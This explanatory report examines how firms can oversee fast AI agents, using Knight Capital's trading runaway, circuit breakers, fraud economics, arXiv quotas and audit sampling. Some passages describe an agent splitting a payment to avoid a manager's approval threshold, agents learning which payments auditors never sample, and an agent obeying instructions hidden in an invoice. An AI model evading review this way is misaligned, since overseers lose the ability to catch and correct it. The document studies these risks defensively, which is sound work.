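From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty code. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring screen did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

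The account had a limit of $2 million. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered within about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so a person watching the screen had to remember it.

In Schwartau's terms, detection time (D) was close to zero and reaction time (R) was 45 minutes. No AI was involved, and an old program repeating one mistake is easier to recognise than an agent making varied and plausible payments. The case is still the best precedent for what happens when a firm runs a machine at full speed and relies on people to decide to stop it.

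### Limits on orders and pauses in trading

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this. Since July 2011, it had required brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset financial limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned.

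Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a settlement with the SEC, in the first case the regulator brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Orders blocked by automatic limits seldom make the news, so there is little public evidence of successes. One exception is from May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning about the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell shares gradually over the day. That gradual pace gave the trader time to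 cancel the order, after the program had sold $1.4 billion.

Stock exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone when prices move too far. American exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

The evidence on circuit breakers is mostly favourable. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an automatic mechanism in Chicago paused trading in a leading index contract for five seconds. Prices steadied soon after trading resumed. In March 2020 the market-wide halt took effect four times, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. The exchanges were partly judging their own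 mechanism, though, and nobody knows what prices would have done without it.

China had the opposite experience when it introduced trading halts in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the system. Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in and so help to trigger the halt. The narrow gap between the two thresholds probably made this worse.

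A pause works by giving people time to find out what is going on and place new orders, so someone has to use it to investigate. If a firm pauses its agents for 15 minutes and then restarts them with the same instructions and information, they may well carry on as before.

### Fixes and attacks

When a software company releases a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, and then attack anyone who has not installed it yet. In Schwartau's formula, P is the time attackers need to prepare the attack, and most of R is the time users take to install the fix.

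Preparing such an attack used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had prepared one for a Linux flaw in under a day for under $2,000, and one for another flaw in half a day for under $1,000. The model had picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones, and more than half of its attempts produced a working attack. Both published examples required a permission that most well-secured machines disable.

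Actual attacks have changed less than these results might suggest. The security firm VulnCheck tracks flaws that attackers are known to have used, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 that it added between January and June. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 per cent, and the number attacked within a month of publication was roughly 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent from the previous six months. Attackers are known to have used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with the help of AI, or 1.3 per cent, close to the rate for flaws in general.

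VulnCheck concluded that the danger had been real but modest, and overhyped. That is a fair reading of the first half of 2026, when few attackers had access to the strongest models. But evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, so the figures for recent flaws will rise.

Google's researchers put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average has since turned negative, meaning that attacks now begin, on average, before the fix is out. This is compatible with VulnCheck's median of 80 days because Google's figure is a mean, and a few flaws that attackers exploited long before anyone fixed them can pull a mean below zero. Installing fixes faster would not have prevented the first attacks on those flaws.

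The median time to install a fix for a software flaw grew by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), which summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Attackers got in through such flaws in 31 per cent of breaches, more than by any other route. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in these attacks more to the backlog of uninstalled fixes than to AI, though they expect new AI models to make the problem worse.

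Governments have responded by shortening deadlines. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first, and warned that AI may further reduce the time they have. According to CyberScoop, agencies get three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of CISA's risk criteria, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The check is needed because three days may be too slow. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, will make matching rules mandatory for those services on 7 December 2026.

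Defenders can use the same models, and Carlini and colleagues expect them to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because they can find and repair flaws before releasing a program. But they expect a difficult transition, and in their own work repairs lagged behind discovery. When they published, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. People had to confirm the serious reports before passing them on, and other people had to write, test and release the repairs. Models can do much of this work too, and Carlini and colleagues recommend using them for it.

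The advice to install fixes automatically wherever possible carries its own risk, because it removes the days a cautious firm would spend testing them. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A supplier can limit such damage by updating a small share of machines first and watching them for a few hours before updating the rest.

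### When stopping is too late

Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. When Knight's program stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and its loss came from those.

Some actions do all their harm at once, so they have to be checked before an agent takes them. If an agent emails the payroll to a stranger or deletes the only copy of a building's drawings, detecting it afterward is too late to prevent the harm. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents, but even nine seconds would be too late to stop a secret from leaking.

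Even where reversal is possible, someone usually bears the loss. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. After Knight's software fault, they cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Cancelling the rest would have shifted Knight's loss to traders who had bought and sold in good faith.

A firm can often make an action reversible by delaying its effect. For example, a payment to a new bank account could wait two working days before the money leaves, and a deleted file could stay in a separate folder for a month. By Schwartau's rule, the hold must last longer than it takes to detect the problem and cancel. A monthly check would need a hold of more than a month. If the bookkeeper looks at new accounts every working day and can cancel a payment the same afternoon, two working days are enough. With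 a hold of two calendar days, a payment entered on Friday evening would leave on Sunday, before the bookkeeper's next check.

Most suppliers give the building firm 30 days to pay, so the hold does it almost no harm. A hold would be useless for a share trader or for an agent defending a network during an attack, because their work has to be fast to be valuable. Those uses have to rely on caps and automatic stops.

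### False alarms

Automatic stops also interrupt agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose the firm runs 50 agents, a monitor checks each one every minute, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping an agent by mistake. The monitor would make 72,000 checks a day and cause about seven false stops, or roughly 2,600 false stops a year. If each costs $50 in delay and staff time, the firm pays about $131,000 a year. The monitor is worth having if it prevents one runaway like those in the table above, but with one real case a year, staff would see about 2,600 false stops for each real one and would soon learn to restart agents without checking why they stopped.

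Requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all of the false stops if the monitor's errors were independent. However, an unusual but legitimate invoice that causes a false alarm in one minute will probably cause another in the next. The rule would also add two minutes of exposure, or $10,000 at ten payments of $500 a minute.

The harm a false stop does depends on the agent's work. Knight's order program handled about 1 per cent of trading in American shares, so an unnecessary shutdown would have left many customers' orders unfilled. That may explain some reluctance to install an automatic stop, but the program's fault cost more than $10 million a minute. An outsider who learns what triggers a stop can also cause one on purpose, for instance by flooding the firm with strange invoices on the day wages are due.

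The building firm can match the response to the strength of the evidence. It can hold a doubtful payment while the agent continues with the others, so that a false alarm requires only a phone call to the supplier. Total spending above the daily cap is stronger evidence that something has gone wrong, so in that case the payment system should stop the agent before anyone investigates.

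## Limits on the number of attempts and the number of identities

A spending cap limits how much the building firm's own agents can lose, but not how many strangers can try to cheat the firm. Suppose a fraudster emails small businesses a false invoice for $500, and one business in a thousand pays. Each attempt brings in 50 cents on average. If he looks up each business's suppliers and writes a convincing invoice himself, spending $5 worth of his time, he loses $4.50 per attempt. If an agent does the work for 5 cents, he makes 45 cents per attempt, or $450,000 from a million invoices.

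An attempt pays when

p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost of trying. With a gain of $500, the person needs more than one success in 100 attempts and the agent more than one in 10,000. The cost of trying is friction, and it is part of the reason a small firm sees so few well-made forgeries.

### Why most people escape most attacks

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, used similar arithmetic to explain why so few internet users come to harm. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he pointed out that most users never experience most attacks, whereas security experts often imagine an attacker who will try everything against one victim and succeed if her defences have a single gap. He separated scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each one.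 Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, are scalable. Sending ten million costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

Targeted attacks are more convincing, but the effort grows with the number of targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would take far more effort than the information is worth.

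An attacker also bears the cost of failed attempts. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking it would be profitable. If 1 per cent of people are viable, attacking everyone is profitable only when the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise the attacker has to select targets, using clues such as where they live and work.

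In Herley's main example, an attacker given one viable target and one non-viable target can tell which is which nine times out of ten. The table follows that example and adds dollar amounts and a last row for a much cheaper attack.

| Viable targets | Gain from a success | Cost of an attempt | Viable targets attacked | Other people attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $1 | 82% | 18% |
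| 1 in 100 | $10 | $1 | 34% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 | 1 cent | 99% | 64% |

When viable targets become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24, because the attacker attacks only the most promising targets. If the cost is then cut to a cent, nearly three times as many people become victims as in the second row, and about 40 times as many are attacked.

Herley thought the same reasoning explained why fraudsters who promise West African riches tell such unlikely stories. The first email is almost free, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. An absurd story puts off sceptics, who would waste the fraudster's time. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on success rates, and suggests that the format may be what beginners with little money can afford. If Herley is right, a fraudster whose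 agent handles the correspondence for pennies has much less reason to put anyone off, so the stories should become more believable.

### What automated deception costs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured the cost and success of automated phishing, using models that are now far out of date. They sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, mostly from universities. Ordinary spam got 12 per cent of its recipients to click a link. An email by human experts got 54 per cent, and so did emails from a tool that looked each person up online and wrote to them without human help. Researching and writing one such email by hand took about 34 minutes. The tool did it for about 4 cents, or about $40,000 for a million people.

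The volunteers had given their field of work and were expecting marketing emails, so strangers would probably click less often. Heiding and colleagues assumed that only 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payoff, a rate they took from legitimate online marketing, and that the average payoff is $136. The table applies their figures to an attacker whose time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia.

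| | Human expert | Automated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Human time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost per email | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Profit per email | −$1.01 | $1.58 |

The two emails bring in the same revenue, and the whole difference in profit comes from labour. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of developing the tool at $16,120. An attacker would recover that after about 10,200 emails, or sooner if a coding agent wrote the tool.

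In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks befriending someone online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff did nothing but find targets and chat with them. Because chatting takes so long, they dropped anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

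Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an agent could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46 per cent) and the human partner four (18 per cent). The result is good evidence that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week. It is weaker evidence that an agent is more persuasive than a professional swindler, because the sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training.

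Insiders said cost was still the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than a model. Senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim hands over the money. The labour filter depends on attackers having to pay for labour, and these gangs had already got round it by forcing people to work. Automation would let others run the same fraud without a guarded compound that police can raid.

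Fraud losses are rising, though the totals do not show how much of the rise involves AI. American consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, up from $12 billion the year before, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated in January 2026 that scams linked to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. This gap may exist simply because large operations are more likely to buy such tools.

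Defenders can use agents to make each scam attempt take more resources again. Satyam and colleagues modelled decoys, agents that pose as victims and keep the scammer talking until he reveals where to send the money. The destination is usually a mule account, the bank account of someone the scammers have recruited, often through a fake job offer. Investigators can then get the account closed.

Closing accounts matters more than wasting the scammer's time. In the false-invoice example, at 5 cents an attempt, decoys that only failed to pay would have to make up 90 per cent of the targets before the fraud stopped being profitable. If one decoy in ten also exposed an account that cost $100 to replace, about 4 per cent would be enough. These amounts are invented, but Satyam and colleagues also found in their simulations that scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys are common enough. Scammers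 can respond by screening for decoys, but this makes them slower to ask real victims for money. Under the model's baseline assumptions, defenders have the advantage when both sides improve at the same pace, though nobody has tested this against scammers who are agents.

### arXiv's cap on papers

Writing a scientific paper used to take months, so even a website that accepted papers from almost anyone received a manageable number. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has volunteer moderators who check that each submission meets basic standards. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, that before AI there was a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could write papers, and that moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. Institutions rarely say so plainly that they relied on a human limit, and arXiv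 did so only after the limit had stopped holding.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the cap) | 42,152 |

arXiv had already tried several other restrictions. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had been enough. Gault (2026) recounts these steps for the news site 404 Media. Later came a year's suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", according to CERN Courier (2026), so the penalty catches careless authors more easily than careful ones.

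On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. According to the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. An older rule allowing only three papers under consideration at once stayed in force. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and using up the moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks.

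Submissions then rose to a record in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. The increase over September was 4 per cent, slightly faster than the 3 per cent a month that doubles submissions in two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived in October without it. But the cap probably can't reduce the total much, since 21,076 people using their full allowance would be enough to send in October's papers. It restrains someone who sends 20 papers a month, but has no effect on 20,000 people who used to send one a year and now send one a month.

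It may still divide the moderators' time more fairly, as Dietterich wanted. Tracking the delays and the share of papers from the heaviest submitters would help show whether it does.

The limit is also easy to get round because it applies to whoever submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have their members take turns submitting. Counting every author would prevent this but would shut out the big physics experiments, some of which publish more than two papers a month with thousands of names on each.

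Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap, arguing that the moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record, even though a researcher with AI tools may honestly get from a question to a result in days. She is right that the cap treats a fast, careful researcher like a spammer. arXiv seems to accept part of this objection, since Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

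### Grants, bug reports and public comments

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, set a stricter quota. In July 2025 it announced a limit of six applications a year for each principal investigator, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Each application counts toward the limit of everyone leading the project, so co-leaders cannot take turns submitting, as arXiv's authors can. Applications also normally come through a university or similar institution, so it is hard to invent a false applicant. NIH said that few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the quota should restrict few honest researchers.

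The curl project, which makes a free program that transfers data for a huge number of devices, changed the other side of the inequality. It used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from over 15 per cent to under 5 per cent in 2025, as people sent in plausible text that AI had written. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying, which reduced G and left c unchanged. Someone who wants only money no longer has a reason to send a worthless report, but a skilled researcher who lives on such rewards also has less reason to look at curl.

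Public consultations are easier to flood because comments are counted regardless of quality. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each, many of them in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student used software to submit another 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

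This happened before language models could write well, and much of the text was repetitive, which helped investigators. An agent could now make every comment different for less than 50 cents. A limit of one comment per name would not have stopped the student, because he could invent as many names as he liked.

### One actor with many accounts

John Douceur, another Microsoft researcher, described this weakness in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. Douceur concluded that such attacks are always possible in a computer network without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. One possible defence is to have every participant solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, since a single computer pretending to be ten would have to solve ten. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest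 participant can still pose as 1,000 participants. If the puzzles come at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and pose as any number of participants.

A limit per account therefore works only as well as the price of an account allows. If an account costs a and survives k attempts before someone closes it, an attempt pays when

p × G > c + a / k

Heiding and colleagues met this cost in practice. Spam filters start blocking a web domain after about 100 emails, and a new domain costs about $1, which adds a cent to each email. Scammers in the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a fake profile. For an attempt that costs 5 cents and brings in 50 cents on average, the results are:

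| Price of an account | Attempts before it closes | Cost per attempt | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Any number | $0.05 | $0.45 |
| $1 | 100 | $0.06 | $0.44 |
| $70 | 1,000 | $0.12 | $0.38 |
| $70 | 100 | $0.75 | −$0.25 |
| $70 | 2 | $35.05 | −$34.55 |

A quota on attempts makes no difference to profit when accounts are free, but it greatly reduces profit when they are expensive, provided it caps the total over an account's whole life. A monthly quota of two still allows 240 attempts over ten years, which lowers the cost per attempt to 34 cents and makes the attempt profitable again.

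The attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. On the login page described earlier, someone who makes ten guesses at each of a million accounts would get into about 22 of them on average, despite the lockout. The site can detect this only by counting wrong guesses across all accounts.

Splitting a transaction works the same way. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so money launderers learned to make several smaller deposits, often with helpers at different branches. Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986, and banks must add up each customer's cash deposits for the day. The law could rely partly on the tedium of splitting, because someone had to queue to make each deposit.

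If the building firm requires a manager's signature on any payment above $10,000, an agent could enter a $100,000 invoice as eleven payments of about $9,100 each. The agent may have no dishonest intent, because splitting the invoice may just be the quickest way to finish the task. The firm can stop this by applying the threshold to the total paid to each supplier over a period, for example 30 days, which takes a computer almost no work. A dishonest agent would then have to divide the money among eleven suppliers, so the firm also needs to know whether those suppliers are different companies.

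### What could replace the cost of labour

Institutions can add an explicit cost or limit where effort used to provide one. The four main options have different side effects.

| Replacement | Whom it excludes | Cost in privacy | Can a person lend it to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | People with little money or no means of paying online | The payment usually reveals a name | Lending is unnecessary, because anyone who pays can use agents |
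| Quota per person | Unusually productive people | The institution must know who everyone is | Yes, by submitting work for someone else |
| Proof of personhood | People without documents, or who refuse a body scan | The issuer may hold documents or scans | Yes, by handing over the credential |
| Registered agent identity | Hobbyists and small firms that cannot meet the requirements | It ties an agent's actions to its owner | Yes, by registering someone else's agents |

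Extra accounts do not help an attacker avoid a fee, because he pays for every attempt whatever name he uses. A fee of 45 cents would remove all the profit from the false invoices. But email is free to send, and nobody can impose a fee on all of it. Fees suit institutions that control how people submit to them, such as a journal or a reward programme.

A refundable deposit burdens honest people less than a non-refundable fee. Suppose a software project asks for $20 with each bug report and keeps it if the report is worthless. If the project keeps the deposit for 95 per cent of worthless reports and, by mistake, 5 per cent of sincere ones, a worthless report costs its sender $19 on average and a sincere one costs $1. That would deter anyone with only a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 reward, since that chance is worth $10. But $20 is a lot of money in some countries, and someone still has to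 read every report.

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer work on a puzzle for a few seconds before each email. The sender needs no bank card and reveals no name, but the puzzle is a poor defence against agents, whose owners have plenty of computing power. It would slow down an old phone more than a data centre.

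Enforcing a quota on each person requires a way to recognise when the same person returns. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed one in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person no more than one credential. Cryptography would let the holder prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing which one is hers. She would have one pseudonym per site, different on each, so a site could limit her to a single account but could not link it to her accounts elsewhere. The World project, which scans people's irises, already issues something similar.

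This protects privacy much better than uploading a passport, provided the issuer keeps its records safe, since people can't replace their irises if a scan is stolen. But it excludes many people if it depends on official documents, which the World Bank estimates roughly 800 million people lack.

A personhood credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that a person is using it now. This is not a problem when someone lets her own agents use her credential. If she runs 50 copies, they all share one quota, so the site can enforce the limit without counting them. The danger is a market in other people's credentials. Banks already face this problem with mule accounts. They check their customers' identities, but fraudsters still find people who will lend an account, some without understanding what they have agreed to.

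Someone who can only ever have one credential should at least want more money for lending it than for a spare email address, particularly if she could lose access to services she needs because of misuse. But the privacy protection weakens the quota. A site that catches a borrowed credential can ban the pseudonym, but other sites cannot recognise its owner, so the fraudster can keep using the credential elsewhere. In the formula, k becomes the number of attempts per site times the number of sites. An issuer could let sites report serious abuse and then withdraw the credential, but this would also give the issuer the power to shut someone out of much of the internet.

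The NIST draft on agent identity would make it possible to register agents, which would let a site count all of one owner's agents together. Registration works where a site can turn away everyone who has not registered, as a payment system can, but it works badly on a site that also admits people, because an agent can log in as its owner and claim to be human. It also depends on the identity of the owner, because if companies can register agents, a fraudster can set up more companies. In several American states, each company costs about $100 to set up, not much more than the scammers paid for a fake profile.

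The building firm needs to know whether the money will go to a real supplier, not whether a person or an agent wrote the invoice. Before paying a new supplier, it could confirm that the bank account is in the supplier's name and call the supplier on a number that does not come from the invoice. The fraudster can still send a million invoices for 5 cents each, but to pass each firm's account check he needs a bank account in a matching name, and the bank will close that account once someone reports it.

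## Review of a sample

The building firm can call each new supplier because it seldom takes on a new one, but it cannot investigate every payment, email and file change its agents make. Most organisations handle this with sample review, in which they check a fraction of the work and infer the state of the rest.

The inspector at the school site checks samples of the concrete. He fills a few moulds from some of the deliveries, lets the concrete harden and crushes it in a press to measure its strength. He can't test the building itself this way because the test destroys the concrete. A factory might test 80 parts from a delivery of 5,000 and send the whole delivery back if more than two are faulty. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns. They pick most of these because something looks wrong, but the American tax service also audits a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid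 overall.

### What auditors can infer

Auditors of American listed companies work under *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard. In one of its examples, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements totaling $3,000. She multiplies by 20 to estimate a total overstatement of $60,000, compares this with the largest error she can tolerate, and allows for the risk that her sample was unrepresentative.

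She can also use a sample to test a control, such as a required second approval. If she can tolerate staff skipping it 5 per cent of the time and finds no failures among 60 payments, she may conclude that the risk is acceptably low, because with a true failure rate of 5 per cent she would find no failures only about 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). But a 5 per cent failure rate means 25 unapproved payments a day if clerks make 500, and 25,000 if agents make 500,000.

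Auditors are much more cautious about fraud. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* warns that procedures that are good at finding errors may not find fraud, because thieves forge documents and get other people to confirm false explanations. Auditors rarely authenticate documents, and the standard does not expect them to be experts at it. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, takes the same view and adds that fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by employees, since managers can override controls. Both standards ask for "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that staff usually follow a procedure, but much weaker evidence that nobody is stealing.

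The PCAOB considers sampling generally unsuitable for controls that depend mainly on separation of duties or that leave no documents to examine. AI agents may make these controls easier to audit, because a payment system can record which agent performed each step.

### The chance of finding a bad action

Suppose a reviewer checks a random fraction f of all actions, and k of the actions are bad. The chance that she finds at least one has the same form as the chance that at least one participant reports a scheme:

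1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If agents take a million actions and reviewers check 0.1 per cent of them, the results are:

| Bad actions in a million | Chance that a 0.1% sample finds at least one | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |

Sampling is good at finding things that happen often, but a single action can do serious harm. If an agent deletes the firm's only backup, a reviewer would have to check nearly everything the agent did to be confident of finding the deletion.

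Faster agents also reduce the share of work that a reviewer can cover. A manager who reviews 50 payments a day covers 10 per cent of 500 payments, but only 0.01 per cent of 500,000. Her chance of finding a bad payment hardly changes if bad payments increase in proportion to the total. If 1 per cent are bad, she has about a 40 per cent chance of finding one on any day at either volume. For the same reason, auditors need to sample hardly any more items from a large population than from a moderately large one. But if exactly five payments a day are bad at both volumes, her chance of finding one falls from 41 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

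Even when the rate of bad payments stays at 1 per cent, she goes from missing four or five a day to missing nearly 5,000. She can still learn that the firm has a problem, but she can no longer find most of them.

A flaw that affects a fraction p of actions has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing in a random sample of n actions. In a sample of 300, a flaw that affects 1 per cent of actions has a 95 per cent chance of appearing, but one that an unusual invoice triggers once in 100,000 actions has only a 0.3 per cent chance. Clerks making 500 payments a day would encounter the rarer flaw about once every 200 days, while agents making 500,000 a day would encounter it about five times a day.

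A rule of thumb in statistics is that after n clean results, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the manager would need 300,000 clean results. At 50 reviews a day, that would take more than 16 years.

### A thousand results from one model

Suppose the manager finds that an agent paid the wrong account because it took the number from an old invoice attached to the new one. If a clerk had done this, his colleagues might never make the same mistake, but other copies of the model probably will when they process a similar invoice. The firm can search its records for such invoices, correct the instructions for every copy and rerun the old cases to see whether the correction worked. One finding can therefore help the firm catch and prevent more errors than it would with clerks.

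Clean results are worth less, for the same reason. Survey researchers know this problem from sampling in clusters. Ten people from one village tell them less about a country than ten people from ten villages, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

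Here n is the number of observations, m the number in each cluster, and ρ the correlation between observations in the same cluster. The values of ρ in the table are invented, and a firm would have to measure its own.

| 1,000 reviewed payments | m | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of 1,000 clerks | 1 | Any | 1,000 |
| Ten from each of 100 clerks | 10 | 0.1 | 526 |
| All from copies of one model | 1,000 | 0.01 | 91 |
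| All from copies of one model | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

If the manager draws 1,000 of March's payments at random, they measure March's error rate equally well whether clerks or copies made them. But she can conclude less about April if copies made them. A hundred clerks have different habits, so their average error rate will probably change little. The copies share the same habits, so if a large supplier redesigns its invoices in April, all of them could misread the new invoices, while only some of the clerks may.

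The way reviewers choose actions can also create clusters. Suppose the manager opens 20 agent sessions and reads 50 actions in each. An agent that has misunderstood its task may get most of a session wrong, so errors within a session can be correlated. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 actions give about as much information as 39 independent ones. She could take one action from each of 1,000 sessions instead, but an action is harder to judge without the rest of its session.

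The firm can learn more from clean results by spreading its reviews across suppliers, invoice formats and times of the month. It should also restart its count of clean results whenever it changes the model or its instructions, since results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

### Assumptions that agents can break

All these calculations assume that the people or agents under review cannot predict what the reviewer will pick. The IAASB requires auditors to make their procedures partly unpredictable, because insiders who know the usual ones can more easily hide fraud. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* suggests testing items outside the usual selection criteria, or arriving unannounced. A clerk may need years to work out that the auditor never looks at payments below $2,000, but an agent could find this in a policy file, and every copy that shares its memory would then know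 it.

A predictable sample is easy to fix. If a system that the agents cannot read or alter draws the sample at random after they have acted, speed and patience won't help them predict it, so the draw is a hard barrier. The draw must cover everything the agents did because, as the PCAOB points out, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

Reviewers must also recognise a bad action when they see it. If they recognise it with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)ᵏ. If d is one half, the 63 per cent in the first row of the earlier table drops to 39 per cent.

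For some agent actions, d can be very low. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another project with different build instructions. A reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen, however long she looks at it.

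Sampling also works best when the harm is spread over many actions. A clerk who makes ten false payments a month, because larger ones would attract attention, makes 120 in a year. A 2 per cent sample would have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An agent following instructions hidden in an invoice has no job to protect and might send the whole sum at once. The same sample would then have a 2 per cent chance of including the payment.

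The spending cap described earlier helps restore this assumption. With a cap of $5,000 a day, an agent would need at least 100 payments over 100 days to steal $500,000. A random 3 per cent sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, though possibly only after most of the money had gone.

### Weighting the sample by possible harm

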